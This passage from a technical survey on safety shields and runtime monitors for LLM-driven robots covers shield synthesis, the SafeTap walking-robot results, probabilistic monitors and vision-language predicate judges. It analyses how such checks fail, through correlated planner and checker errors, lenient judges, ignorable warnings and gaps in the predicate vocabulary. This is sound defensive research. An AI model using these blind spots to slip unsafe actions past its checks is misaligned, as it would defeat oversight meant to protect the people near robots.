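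The calculation runs backwards. It starts with the set $D_0$ of states that break the rule, which here means any speed above 3 on slippery ground. It then adds every state $s$ from which some move $e$ by the environment leaves the robot no action $a$ that avoids the set:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \exists e\; \forall a\;\; \mathrm{next}(s,e,a) \in D_i \,\}.$$

The first round adds speeds of 6 or more on dry ground, and the second adds nothing, so the calculation stops. The remaining states are the *winning region*, from which the robot can always keep the rule. A shield allows only actions that lead to this region. It would stop the robot speeding up from 5 to 6 on dry ground, well before any violation.

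The limit depends on the model's assumptions. If the robot had to set its speed before it detected the ground, the limit would be 3 everywhere. If the ground always became damp for at least one step before turning slippery, the robot could travel at up to 7 on dry ground and up to 5 on damp ground.

Some sets of rules are impossible for any robot to keep. Suppose a second rule requires a speed of at least 6 on dry ground. The robot could keep either rule alone, but when dry ground turns slippery it can slow only to 4, which is too fast for the first rule. A specification is *realizable* if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does, so this pair of rules is unrealizable. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that no shield exists if there is no safe action, and that the practical remedy is to lower the requirements.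 *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a way to verify beforehand that a shield will always have a safe action available, including for rules that depend on the past, such as not moving in loops.

### From traffic lights to learning robots

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues designed the first shields, described in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), to protect hardware controllers that were too complex to verify in full. One example is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads may never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before the green light passes from one road to the other.

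Schneider's monitor stops a program that is about to break a rule. A traffic light has to show something at every moment, so its shield must correct a wrong output immediately, without knowing what will come next. Bloem and colleagues also required *minimum interference*, meaning the shield changes the output only when necessary and as little as possible. Without this requirement, a shield could obey all three rules by showing red in both directions all day, which would stop all traffic.

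The test used a traffic-light controller with two deliberate bugs. One bug occasionally made the controller switch the green light straight from the farm road to the highway. The shield replaced that single output with red for both roads and let the next one through unchanged. Computing this shield took a fraction of a second.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to programs that learn by trial and error, which may otherwise have to crash many times before they learn to avoid crashing. They give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

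In their water tank example, the tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 liters per second flow in while a valve is open, up to 1 liter per second may flow out, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. The shield again acts in advance, refusing to open the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters and the level must stay below 100. The software derived the 93-liter limit, which was not written into the rules, from a game with 602 states, and computed the shield in less than a second.

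Alshiekh and colleagues placed the shield either before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, much as SELP masks words. A shield placed after it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second position also suits a finished planner, because the planner needs no information about the shield. If the planner ranks several actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

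They tested shields on grid-world robots, a simulated car, an Atari game and the tank. The shielded programs followed the rules throughout, and most also learned faster. In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues extended the method from true-or-false signals to real-valued ones, such as continuous sensor readings.

Some later work uses "shield" more loosely. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* calls the invariants it monitors on a real robot a "runtime shield". *MENTOR* (2026) applies the idea to software agents that follow procedural manuals. It blocks tool calls that would violate the manual and suggests how to make progress.

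### What the guarantee covers

Let $M$ be the model of the environment and $\varphi$ the safety rule. If the robot starts in the winning region, then for every sequence of actions that the planner proposes and every behaviour of the environment that $M$ allows,

$$\text{the sequence that the robot carries out} \models \varphi,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". There is no condition on the planner, which may be a language model that misreads the scene or even one that tries to cause harm. The guarantee instead depends on four other conditions:

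- The model allows everything relevant that the real surroundings can do.
- The shield receives correct values for the predicates.
- The robot carries out the action that the shield outputs.
- The formula expresses what its designers meant.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model and the events so far could then force a violation. A more permissive shield would therefore need a more precise model.

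Their construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the robot, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. If the real tank did something that the model rules out, the shield would permit every action from then on. A robot therefore needs a fallback, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action, such as braking or landing, when the robot is outside the winning region.

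Planning for the worst case can also be too strict. A drone in gusty wind might never be certain of missing a building. A *probabilistic shield* allows an action if the chance of a crash within a set number of steps is at most $\varepsilon$, assuming the drone flies as safely as it can after that action. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a shield with $\varepsilon = 0$ forced the drone into a long detour around the buildings. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ or $0.05$, the drone could fly between them, and it learned faster.

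Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole mission. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with an overall risk limit of 10% and four successive steps, each offering a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose the safe one at every later step. An agent that takes the risk at all four steps has a $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ chance of disaster. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove that their shield allows only policies that meet the overall limit, even if the transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets.

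### SafeTap: a walking robot in 37 bits

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, put a shield between language models and a simulated four-legged robot. They built on SayTap, a 2023 system in which a language model controls a robot's walk by specifying which feet touch the ground. Their software could in principle have computed a complete controller from the rules, but a small model can't capture real terrain and the physics of each footstep. They therefore had the language models make the decisions and the shield correct them.

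The game needs a finite list of possible actions and surroundings, so SafeTap encodes both as strings of bits, or *bitvectors*.

| Robot's action | Bits | Surroundings | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground now | 4 | Terrain: flat, rocky, slippery or soft | 2 |
| Feet on the ground next | 4 | Slope | 5 |
| Gait: walk, trot, pace or gallop | 2 | Nearness of obstacles | 4 |
| Speed, 0 to 15 | 4 | Wind | 4 |
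| Turn, crouch and jump | 3 | Battery level | 4 |
| | | External disturbance | 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **Total** | **20** |

The rules are LTL formulas that treat parts of these strings as numbers. Examples include

$$\Box(\text{terrain} = \text{slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \le 3),$$
$$\Box(\text{slope} > 8 \rightarrow \text{gait} \ne \text{gallop}),$$
$$\Box(\text{speed} > 10 \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{speed} \le 5).$$

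Ordinary LTL has only true-or-false predicates, so engineers would have to encode a comparison such as "speed ≤ 3" as a formula about individual bits. They can also state assumptions about the surroundings, such as that the slope changes by at most 2 per step.

A program called ShieldBit computes the shield before the robot moves and stores it as a state machine. During a run, the system repeats these steps:

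1. A planning model writes an instruction in English, such as "Climb the slope cautiously." A person can give the instruction instead.
2. A translation model converts it into a 17-bit action, and ordinary code makes sure that every field is valid.
3. The shield looks up its current state, the surroundings and the proposed action in a table.
4. If the action is safe, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a precomputed function supplies a different action.
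5. After a correction, an explanation model describes the reason in English, and the planning model can use this in its next instruction.

The function in the fourth step is a *Skolem function*, meaning a function $h$ for which $R(e,h(e))$ holds for every $e$, where $R(e,a)$ means that action $a$ is acceptable in surroundings $e$. In the paper's example, a user tells the robot to gallop forward quickly on slippery ground, and the shield changes this to a trot at moderate speed.

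Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled all three language-model roles. None of these roles can bypass the shield, so as long as the guarantee's conditions hold, a bad translation may produce a pointless action but not a forbidden one.

### SafeTap's results

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 random scenarios on each of four simulated robots. Each scenario simulated 20 seconds of walking in 1,000 steps, and the terrain switched about 50 times. The table shows the total rule violations.

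| Simulated robot | Human commands | Planner without explanations | Planner with explanations | Any of these with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 84 | 97 | 63 | 0 |
| Research | 102 | 118 | 74 | 0 |
| Heavy payload | 136 | 151 | 98 | 0 |
| Rough terrain | 173 | 194 | 121 | 0 |
| **Total** | **495** | **560** | **356** | **0** |

The shield took about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available per step at 50 steps per second. The paper lists the translation model's time as about 3.6 milliseconds per step. A call to a large language model normally takes far longer, so the figure may be each call's time averaged over many steps.

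Explanations alone reduced the planner's violations from 560 to 356. In a separate test with episodes ten times as long, they reduced repeated unsafe proposals from an average of 42 per robot to 17. An explanation from a language model can be wrong or incomplete, as when GPT-4 left out one of the Safety Chip's outstanding duties. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by deriving small decision trees that show which actions are allowed and why the others are unsafe.

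Rodríguez and Sánchez also gave the robots odd commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", in 40 scenarios per robot. The robots broke the rules 123 times without the shield and never with it. Average speed was 35% lower with the shield, falling from 10.95 to 7.08. The rules are partly meant to slow the robots, but the paper doesn't report the share of tasks completed, so the shield's effect on usefulness is unknown.

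The experiment counted violations of the same specification that the shield enforces, so the zeros, like the Safety Chip's 100%, were certain if the software was correct and the simulator matched the shield's model. The simulator matched in at least one respect, since its slope changed by at most 2 per step, the same limit as in the example assumption. The result shows that the software works as designed, but not that a real robot would stay on its feet. Rodríguez and Sánchez present the work as a first step and leave sensor noise, rounding of real values and the physics of foot contact for later tests on hardware.

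The experiment also didn't compare the shield with a simpler checker, so its results don't show how much looking ahead contributed. None of the printed rules limits how quickly the speed can change. Under those rules, the robot could drop from 15 to 3 in one step, so a precondition on the current action would enforce the speed limit just as well. But the four robots differ in which gait changes they allow, so the full specification may contain rules that require planning ahead.

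The violation counts are hard to reconcile with the printed rules too. A 20-second run can't break the rule that high speed must "eventually" fall, because the robot could always slow down later. The ground was also slippery about a quarter of the time, yet the unshielded robots broke the rules only 123 times in 160,000 steps under odd commands, so they must have slowed to 3 almost every time it was slippery. To average 10.95 overall, they would then have had to average about 13.6 on all other ground, close to the maximum of 15. The tested rules may have differed from the printed examples, or the paper may count violations in a way it doesn't explain.

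### The cost of computing a shield

Könighofer and colleagues explain that solving a game takes time proportional to the size of its graph. The graph grows very fast, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible combinations and each extra rule can multiply the number of memory states. SafeTap's 37 bits allow about 137 billion combinations of action and surroundings. Its software works with whole numbers and comparisons such as "slope > 8" instead of individual bits. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't report how long the computation took.

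Bloem and colleagues computed shields for a chip component that shares a data connection between devices, and found that computing time can rise suddenly. Their program took 0.1 seconds to handle three rules with 12 combined memory states and three output signals. It hadn't finished after an hour on another set of rules that also had 12 states but had seven output signals. The program was a proof of concept running on an ordinary 2015 computer, but faster hardware would help only up to a point. In the worst case, the time needed to compute a controller from an LTL formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, roughly like $2^{2^n}$.

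Engineers can keep the game small by enforcing only a few critical rules and leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields built with such methods can handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

Language models can now do some of this computation. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 1,586 problems from a competition for programs that build circuits from temporal-logic rules. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt, while the best conventional program solved 1,297 with up to an hour for each. When an answer was wrong, a model checker returned a sequence of events in which the circuit broke the rules, and two rounds of corrections raised GPT-5.5's total to 1,467. The model checker verified every accepted answer, so correctness didn't depend on trusting GPT-5.5.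 The task was to build complete circuits, though, and a shield must also leave the planner as much freedom as possible.

### Estimating the risk without a game

A predictive monitor estimates how likely a violation is, instead of working out whether the environment could force one. In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves to fetch a parcel. The rule allows it to be away from the lit stove for ten minutes. Leaving the kitchen doesn't break the rule, but a violation becomes more likely the longer the robot stays away.

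The software records many runs and reduces each moment to a list of true and false predicates. It then counts how often one list follows another. In one set of records, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of about 17%. These probabilities form a *Markov chain*. The monitor uses it to calculate $P_{\text{safe}}$, the probability that the robot will stay safe from its present state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold $\theta$.

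The speed example shows how this differs from a shield. With SafeTap's terrain settings, the ground has a 1.25% chance of turning slippery at each step. A robot that stays at speed 10 would get through 20 steps without a violation with probability

$$P_{\text{safe}} = (1 - 0.0125)^{20} \approx 0.78.$$

A monitor would intervene with $\theta = 0.9$ but not with $\theta = 0.7$. A shield that guards against the worst case would never allow a speed of 10.

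Instead of a worst-case model, a predictive monitor needs recordings of how a particular agent usually behaves, so a new planner would need new recordings. The monitor also doesn't compute a safe alternative. In its basic form, ProbGuard adds a warning to the planner's prompt, but the planner can ignore the warning.

In a simulated home with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it had completed without them. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds, which is slower than SafeTap's table lookup but fast enough for household actions.

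Wang and colleagues also tested the method on driving software in a simulator. The monitor gave a warning before every violation, but the lead time ranged from 0.01 to 38.66 seconds, depending on the scenario and the threshold $\theta$. The shortest lead time is too short for a car to do much. Raising $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.7 in that scenario increased the lead time to about 15 seconds, though a stricter threshold can also cause more false alarms. The driving models came from only 30 recordings per scenario, far fewer than the method needs to formally bound the error in its probabilities.

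## How the checker learns the state of the world

A shield's guarantee holds only if the shield receives correct predicate values, and a simple precondition check depends on them equally. Checkers have estimated these values from simulators, the assumed effects of past actions, object detectors and vision-language models, each of which makes different kinds of errors.

### Simulators and assumed effects

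A household simulator stores the exact position and condition of every object, so a checker that reads this record makes no perceptual mistakes. Yang and colleagues used such a record for the Safety Chip's virtual tests. A physical robot has no such record, so results obtained with one can greatly overstate real performance. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) confirmed that a conventional planner could solve all 75 of their simulated household tasks when it had the full record. When vision-language models instead judged the visible predicates from camera images, with the record still supplying the hidden ones, average success fell to 5%.

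A checker can also work without sensors by assuming that each action has its listed effects, as SAGE does with its five fields. This assumption fails when a grasp slips, when a person moves something, or when the written description leaves out an effect. The errors accumulate because nothing corrects them. If each action has a 95% chance of doing exactly what its description lists, the checker's record of the world has only a $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ probability of still being right after ten actions.

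Looking at the scene after each action limits this drift. Merler and colleagues gave every move in a block-stacking task a 10% chance of failing. The planner still solved 22 of 25 medium-difficulty problems when InternVL3.5 38B, an open vision-language model, checked the effects of each move from an image.

### Object detectors and scene graphs

An object detector finds and names the objects in an image, and some detectors also report each object's condition, such as "microwave: closed". Shin and colleagues trained the vision model in SemGro on labels of this kind. The labels came from a detector they had adapted to the training rooms, so the vision model could learn the detector's mistakes. A new room may also contain things the detector never labelled.

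A *scene graph*, such as RoboGuard's map, adds the relations between objects and keeps objects that are no longer in the camera's view. The checker can then use the entry for a cup in the next room, but that entry becomes false if someone moves the cup. The software must also decide whether a newly detected cup is already in the graph. The system in *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) matches detections by location and description, so a cup that someone carried to another table could be listed twice. In the household tasks, Merler and colleagues had to draw labelled boxes around identical objects, such as `book_1` and `book_2`, because the images alone could not show which was which.

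Conventional planners usually treat any statement missing from the record as false. An undetected cat in a laundry basket therefore becomes an empty basket.

### Vision-language models as judges of predicates

A vision-language model can judge almost any predicate that can be phrased as a question. *ViPlan* turns `holding(bowl)` into "Is the agent holding a bowl?" and reads the model's yes or no. The model first judges every visible predicate, which gives the planner the state it needs to make a plan. It then judges each action's preconditions before the action and its effects afterwards. If an answer differs from what the plan requires, the model judges the whole scene again and the planner makes a new plan.

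The table shows results on the 25 medium-difficulty tasks of each type. In this version, the software also reminded the model of recent checks that had led to problems. All the blocks were in view and differed in color, while the household robot saw only part of a room.

| Model | Blocks: predicates judged correctly | Blocks: tasks solved | Household: predicates judged correctly | Household: tasks solved |
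|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 99% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| InternVL3 78B | 99% | 80% | 63% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 98% | 32% | 74% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98% | 20% | 79% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 94% | 0% | 79% | 0% |

An accuracy of 94% was too low to solve any of the medium block tasks, because one task can require up to 120 judgements and a single wrong value can lead the planner to a dead end. In the household tasks, even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate at judging whether something was open, within reach or next to something else. A kitchen robot's preconditions use these predicates most.

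GPT-5.2 judged 65% to 82% of household predicates correctly, depending on the difficulty level, and the planner solved four of the 75 tasks using its answers. When GPT-5.2 instead chose the actions itself from the same images, it solved 41. This comparison changes the planner as well as the checks, so it does not isolate the effect of wrong checks. However, Merler and colleagues traced most of the planner's failures to misjudged preconditions. Checks that wrongly blocked an action left the planner unable to continue, and checks that wrongly passed one made it attempt the same impossible action repeatedly. The stronger models released since then probably judge predicates better.

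An average can also hide poor accuracy on one or two predicates. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports the accuracy of a vision-language model on two real robots. On the first, a single Franka arm, the model was always right about four predicates and right 60% of the time about the other two. The average is 87%, but if the errors are independent, all six answers are right only 36% of the time. On the second, a two-armed robot, accuracy for each predicate ranged from 88% to 100%.

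### Judging whether an action worked

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on a related question, whether a robot had succeeded at its task. It used 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, most of them by real robots and with no staged failures. It scored models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

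The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The models did well when an object had visibly moved, with a top score of 0.95 on one source. When success depended on contact, as in fitting parts together on an assembly board, no model scored above 0.60. The test did not include the largest commercial models of 2026, but a camera that films the whole workspace may show the contact that determines success in only a few dozen pixels, which would limit any model. Cropping the images to the important region raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

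The five models specially trained to detect robot failures all scored below the general models they were built from. One, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the cases in that test were failures. On a balanced sample, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. If it were used as an effect check, it would make a robot repeat nearly every action that had worked.

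### Answers that come from expectation

A model that has learned what kitchens are usually like can answer many questions without using the image. Merler and colleagues tested this by replacing the images with blank ones while InternVL3.5 38B chose the actions. Its success rate on household tasks was 24% with real or blank images, but on block tasks it fell from 16% to 4% when the images were blank. Success in a simulated home is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image, though the test covered only the model's choice of actions and not its judgement of predicates.

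Navasardyan and colleagues provide more direct, though less systematic, evidence about judges. They read some of the reasoning that Gemma 4 31B wrote before its wrong answers. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In another, one camera made some grapes look as if they were in the gripper while two others showed them on the table, and the model concluded that the gripper held them. Its reasoning often mentioned uncertainty before it answered "success" anyway. Longer reasoning did not help, since wrong answers came with more reasoning on average than right ones. They read only a small share of the errors, from one model and without a fixed procedure, so they do not present this tendency to answer "success" as a statistical result.

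*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) tests the same weakness on 20 images of a robot opening a faucet. In ten of them, the arm is almost exactly where it would be after a success but has not touched the faucet. The model's judgements were substantially more accurate when it also received images of the starting scene and of a successful finish.

### How judgement errors add up

Suppose a judge is right about each predicate 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets a scene with 20 predicates entirely right is

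$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Real errors tend to cluster, because a bad camera angle can spoil several answers at once. Clustering leaves more scenes free of errors, so the 36% estimate is somewhat low. If errors were independent, the judge would have to be right about each predicate 99.7% of the time to get the whole scene right 95% of the time.

A check on one action needs to cover only that action's preconditions. Putting the salmon in the microwave has three. If all three hold, the judge confirms them all with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ and wrongly blocks the action in the other 14% of cases. If the door is closed but the other two conditions hold, the check passes the action only if the judge is wrong about the door and right about the other two, which happens with probability $0.05 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.045$. False blocks are about three times as likely as false passes when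 the judge errs equally often in both directions, but false passes are more likely when it leans towards "yes".

| Constructed judge | Right about true predicates | Right about false predicates | False blocks when all three hold | False passes when the door is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 95% | 95% | 14% | 5% |
| Leans towards "yes" | 99% | 80% | 3% | 20% |

The second judge would seem better in everyday use, because it rarely interrupts the robot.

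### When the planner and the checker share a mistake

Suppose a planner proposes a bad action in 10% of cases and the checker misses 10% of those. The robot then carries out a bad action in $0.10 \times 0.10 = 1\%$ of all cases. Now suppose that the same model, or a similar one, fills both roles, and that in 60% of the bad cases the checker holds the same false belief that misled the planner. Those cases alone give

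$$0.10 \times 0.60 = 6\%$$

false passes. If the checker still misses a tenth of the remaining bad cases, the total is 6.4%.

The 60% is an assumption, but several studies have found that models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this overlap is greater between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and also between more accurate models. Replacing the checker with a better model from another company may therefore bring less independence than expected. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the standard formula for equally correlated errors, $n$ judges with correlation $\rho$ are worth

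$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

Those three studies concern judgements on text. Navasardyan and colleagues found less overlap between models' errors on robot recordings. For an average pair of models, both were wrong in 28% of the cases where at least one was wrong. Even so, a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. All of these figures compare one judge with another. The overlap between a robot's planner and its checker could be larger, because the checker often receives the planner's description of the scene.

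### Sensors that do not depend on the planner

A sensor that measures a physical quantity directly does not depend on a language model's assumptions about kitchens. For example, a force sensor in the gripper could show whether the gripper is holding the grapes. Four of the sources in *FailBench* recorded force or sound, but the models tested received only images and the instruction.

Suppose a camera and a force sensor are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, and the check requires both to confirm a precondition. False passes fall from 5% with one sensor to $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$, while false blocks rise from 5% to $1 - 0.95^2 \approx 10\%$. If the same event misleads both sensors, the gain in safety shrinks, but the extra hardware and most of the false blocks remain.

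Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, keep the language model out of the running system altogether. The model helps engineers turn an industrial safety standard into a formula, which they verify before use. While the robot works, a camera-based detector measures the distance $d$ to the nearest person, and ordinary code tests

$$d \ge v_{\max}\,T_{\text{stop}} + 1.5\,d_{\text{brake}},$$

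where $v_{\max}$ is the highest speed at which person and robot can approach each other, $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the delay between image and stop signal, and $d_{\text{brake}}$ is the robot's longest braking distance. Two small computers run this process separately, so if one fails the other can still stop the robot. The design assumes that they don't both fail at once. This protects against broken hardware, but two copies of the same detector would probably overlook the same person.

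The margin can also make the robot stop unnecessarily. With an approach speed of 2 meters per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.4 meters, the rule requires 0.8 meters, compared with 0.6 without the factor of 1.5. The robot therefore stops for a person standing 0.7 meters away, although it could have moved closer and still braked in time.

### Answering "unknown"

A yes-or-no judge has to guess when evidence is missing. Zhao and colleagues allow a third answer, "unknown". Their software stores two statements for each predicate $P$, $K_P$ ("known to be true") and $K_{\neg P}$ ("known to be false"). If neither holds, $P$ is unknown, and only then can the planner schedule an action to find out, such as opening a drawer or looking into a cup from above.

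They tested this with GPT-4o as the judge, in simulated tasks built from real photographs, with ten runs per task. The robot succeeded in 80% of runs when it had to clear out a drawer with unknown contents, and in 70% when it had to weigh sealed boxes to find the empty ones. The best of four alternatives succeeded in 10% and 0%, respectively. One of the four also used a model to label the predicates but had no "unknown" value, and it failed every run of both tasks.

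The extra looking takes time. In successful runs of the drawer task, the shortest possible plan averaged about 40% of the length of the one the robot carried out. When everything was in view from the start, the robot took no unnecessary steps. The method also assumes that every observation is correct, and a predicate that has become known never goes back to unknown. If someone refills a cup after the robot has found it empty, the robot has no reason to look again.

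How the checker handles "unknown" matters as much as having the value. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) lets the model answer "unknown" but counts this as false. This is cautious for a precondition such as `open(microwave)`, because the check blocks the action. But for a negated precondition such as `not occupied(basket)`, an unknown `occupied(basket)` becomes false, so the precondition becomes true and the check passes even if the basket is occupied. A cautious checker has to block the action on "unknown" in both cases.

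*Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole tasks. Before a simulated robot cooks anything, it opens doors and picks things up to see what is there. It may not take irreversible actions, such as heating, during this stage. The model then chooses whether to proceed, look further or halt. In one test, the robot had to make soup with a carrot, but the kitchen had none. In a correct run, the robot inspected every place where a carrot could be and then halted.

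| Model | Correct halts, instructed to explore and halt if necessary | Correct halts, separate inspection stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 80% |

When all the ingredients were present, the version with a separate stage wrongly halted in one of 80 runs. This low rate of false blocks leaves out runs that used up their allowed inspections. Although the tests assumed that the robot detects every visible object without error, Gemini sometimes found the salt on the left side of a cabinet, treated the whole cabinet as inspected, and missed the pepper on the right. An "unknown" value helps only if the software accurately records where the robot has looked.

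Checking can take much more effort when recognition is imperfect. *Exploration-assisted Bottleneck Transition Toward Robust and Data-efficient Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that moves a rope or cloth and looks again until it recognises the material's state. Its cautious recognition software rejected between 65% and 75% of the cloth states it should have accepted during the first three exploratory moves. A vision-language model in the same role was less cautious, and its false positives built up because each new look was another chance to accept a state wrongly.

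### Conformal prediction

The checker needs a rule for when to mark a value "unknown". A model's own confidence is a poor guide, since a model with 90% confidence may be right far less often. *Conformal prediction* instead uses labelled examples to produce a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For a door, the set can be {open}, {closed} or {open, closed}, where the last means "unknown".

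Engineers first collect $n$ images with known answers. For each image they compute $s_i = 1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and take as the threshold $q$ the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate they will accept. For a new image, the set contains every answer to which the judge gives a probability of at least $1-q$. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the labelled ones, the set contains the truth with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

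With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. Suppose it is 0.8, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the set. If the judge gives "open" a probability of 0.9, the set is {open} and the action passes. If it gives "open" 0.7, both answers enter the set, and the robot has to stop or look again. This is a false block if the door was open.

The guarantee is an average over all images, which can be misleading for a safety check. If 95 of every 100 doors are open, a judge that labels every door open meets the 95% target while passing every bad action. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating only on images in which the precondition is false and choosing a threshold that lets at most 5% of them pass. This limits false passes, but the number of false blocks depends on how well the judge's scores distinguish open doors from closed ones. If the scores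 carry no information about the door, a threshold that stops 95% of bad actions will also stop 95% of good ones.

Navasardyan and colleagues note that most detectors that monitor a robot's control network for signs of failure use conformal prediction but calibrate it only on successful runs. This avoids the need to collect failures, but the resulting guarantee covers only false alarms. With $\alpha = 0.05$, at most about 5% of successful runs should set off the alarm, but there is no guaranteed minimum for the share of failures that the detector catches.

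The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. Clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions make some of these detectors less accurate. Newer versions train on altered examples or adjust the threshold during the run, which restores some of the lost accuracy.

### Shields for a partly hidden world

An ordinary shield looks up the current state in a table, so it needs to know that state exactly. A shield for *partial observation* keeps a set $B$ of all the states that fit what the robot has observed so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new set is

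$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \text{ can follow some } s \in B \text{ under } a, \text{ and } s' \text{ fits } o \,\}.$$

The shield allows an action only if the rules can still be kept from every state in $B$, whatever the robot observes next.

The robot needs a single action that is safe in every state in $B$, not a different safe action for each. Suppose it must put a plastic bowl on one of two burners and knows that one is hot, but not which. There is a safe burner in either case, but neither burner is safe in both. The shield must therefore make sure that the robot checks the burners before it has to put the bowl down. By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues' planner plans a look, it assumes that the result will be the one it needs and makes a new plan if it is not.

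The walking robot from the earlier example may travel at up to 5 on dry ground and 3 on slippery ground, and can slow down by 2 per step. If its sensor returns "unclear", the set $B$ contains both kinds of ground, so the shield limits the speed to 3, even when the ground is dry and the slowdown is unnecessary.

Computing such a shield is also much harder, because the game's positions are sets of states rather than single states. Ten true-or-false predicates give 1,024 states but $2^{1024} - 1$ possible non-empty sets. Only some of these sets can arise in practice, but engineers still have to keep the model very small.

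The guarantee depends on the true state always being in $B$. A confident wrong reading removes it, and the shield then checks actions only against states the robot isn't in. An "unclear" reading avoids this by keeping the true state in $B$. Conformal sets could supply the readings, but at 95% coverage per reading and with independent errors, the true state would remain in $B$ after 20 readings only 36% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require an error rate of 0.25% per reading. The conformal threshold would then need at least 399 labelled examples to exist, and the sets would more often contain both answers.

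## Dangerous plans that break no written rule

In an example from *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks it, and then prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action meets its preconditions, but the salad can make someone ill even if the state estimate is perfectly accurate about where the knife, the board and the food are.

### Three kinds of completeness

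Calling a checker "complete" can mean three things. *Enforcement* is complete if the checker catches every violation of its rules. *Coverage* is complete if those rules address every hazard. *Vocabulary* is complete if the checker's predicates can describe every hazard, whether or not anyone has written a rule about it.

| Kind | Question about the cutting board | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
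| Enforcement | If a rule keeps vegetables off contaminated boards, does the checker always apply it? | A proof about the checker |
| Coverage | Is there such a rule? | Reading the rules, but only for hazards that someone has thought of |
| Vocabulary | Can the state estimate record that a board is contaminated? | Comparing the predicates with the hazard, once someone has thought of it |

A proof about the checker can show only that it enforces its written rules, which is what the guarantees for the Safety Chip and for shields establish. It cannot show that the rules cover the possible dangers or that the checker's vocabulary can describe them, because both depend on what can go wrong in the world.

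A gap in the vocabulary is harder to repair than a missing rule. Let $w_1$ be a kitchen with a contaminated board, $w_2$ the same kitchen with a clean one, and $f$ the function that turns a kitchen into the predicate values the checker receives. If no predicate describes contamination and the checker keeps no record of past events, then

$$f(w_1) = f(w_2),$$

and any rule must give the same verdict in both kitchens. Allowing the vegetables is a false pass in $w_1$, and blocking them is a false block in $w_2$. SAGE's five fields have this limitation.

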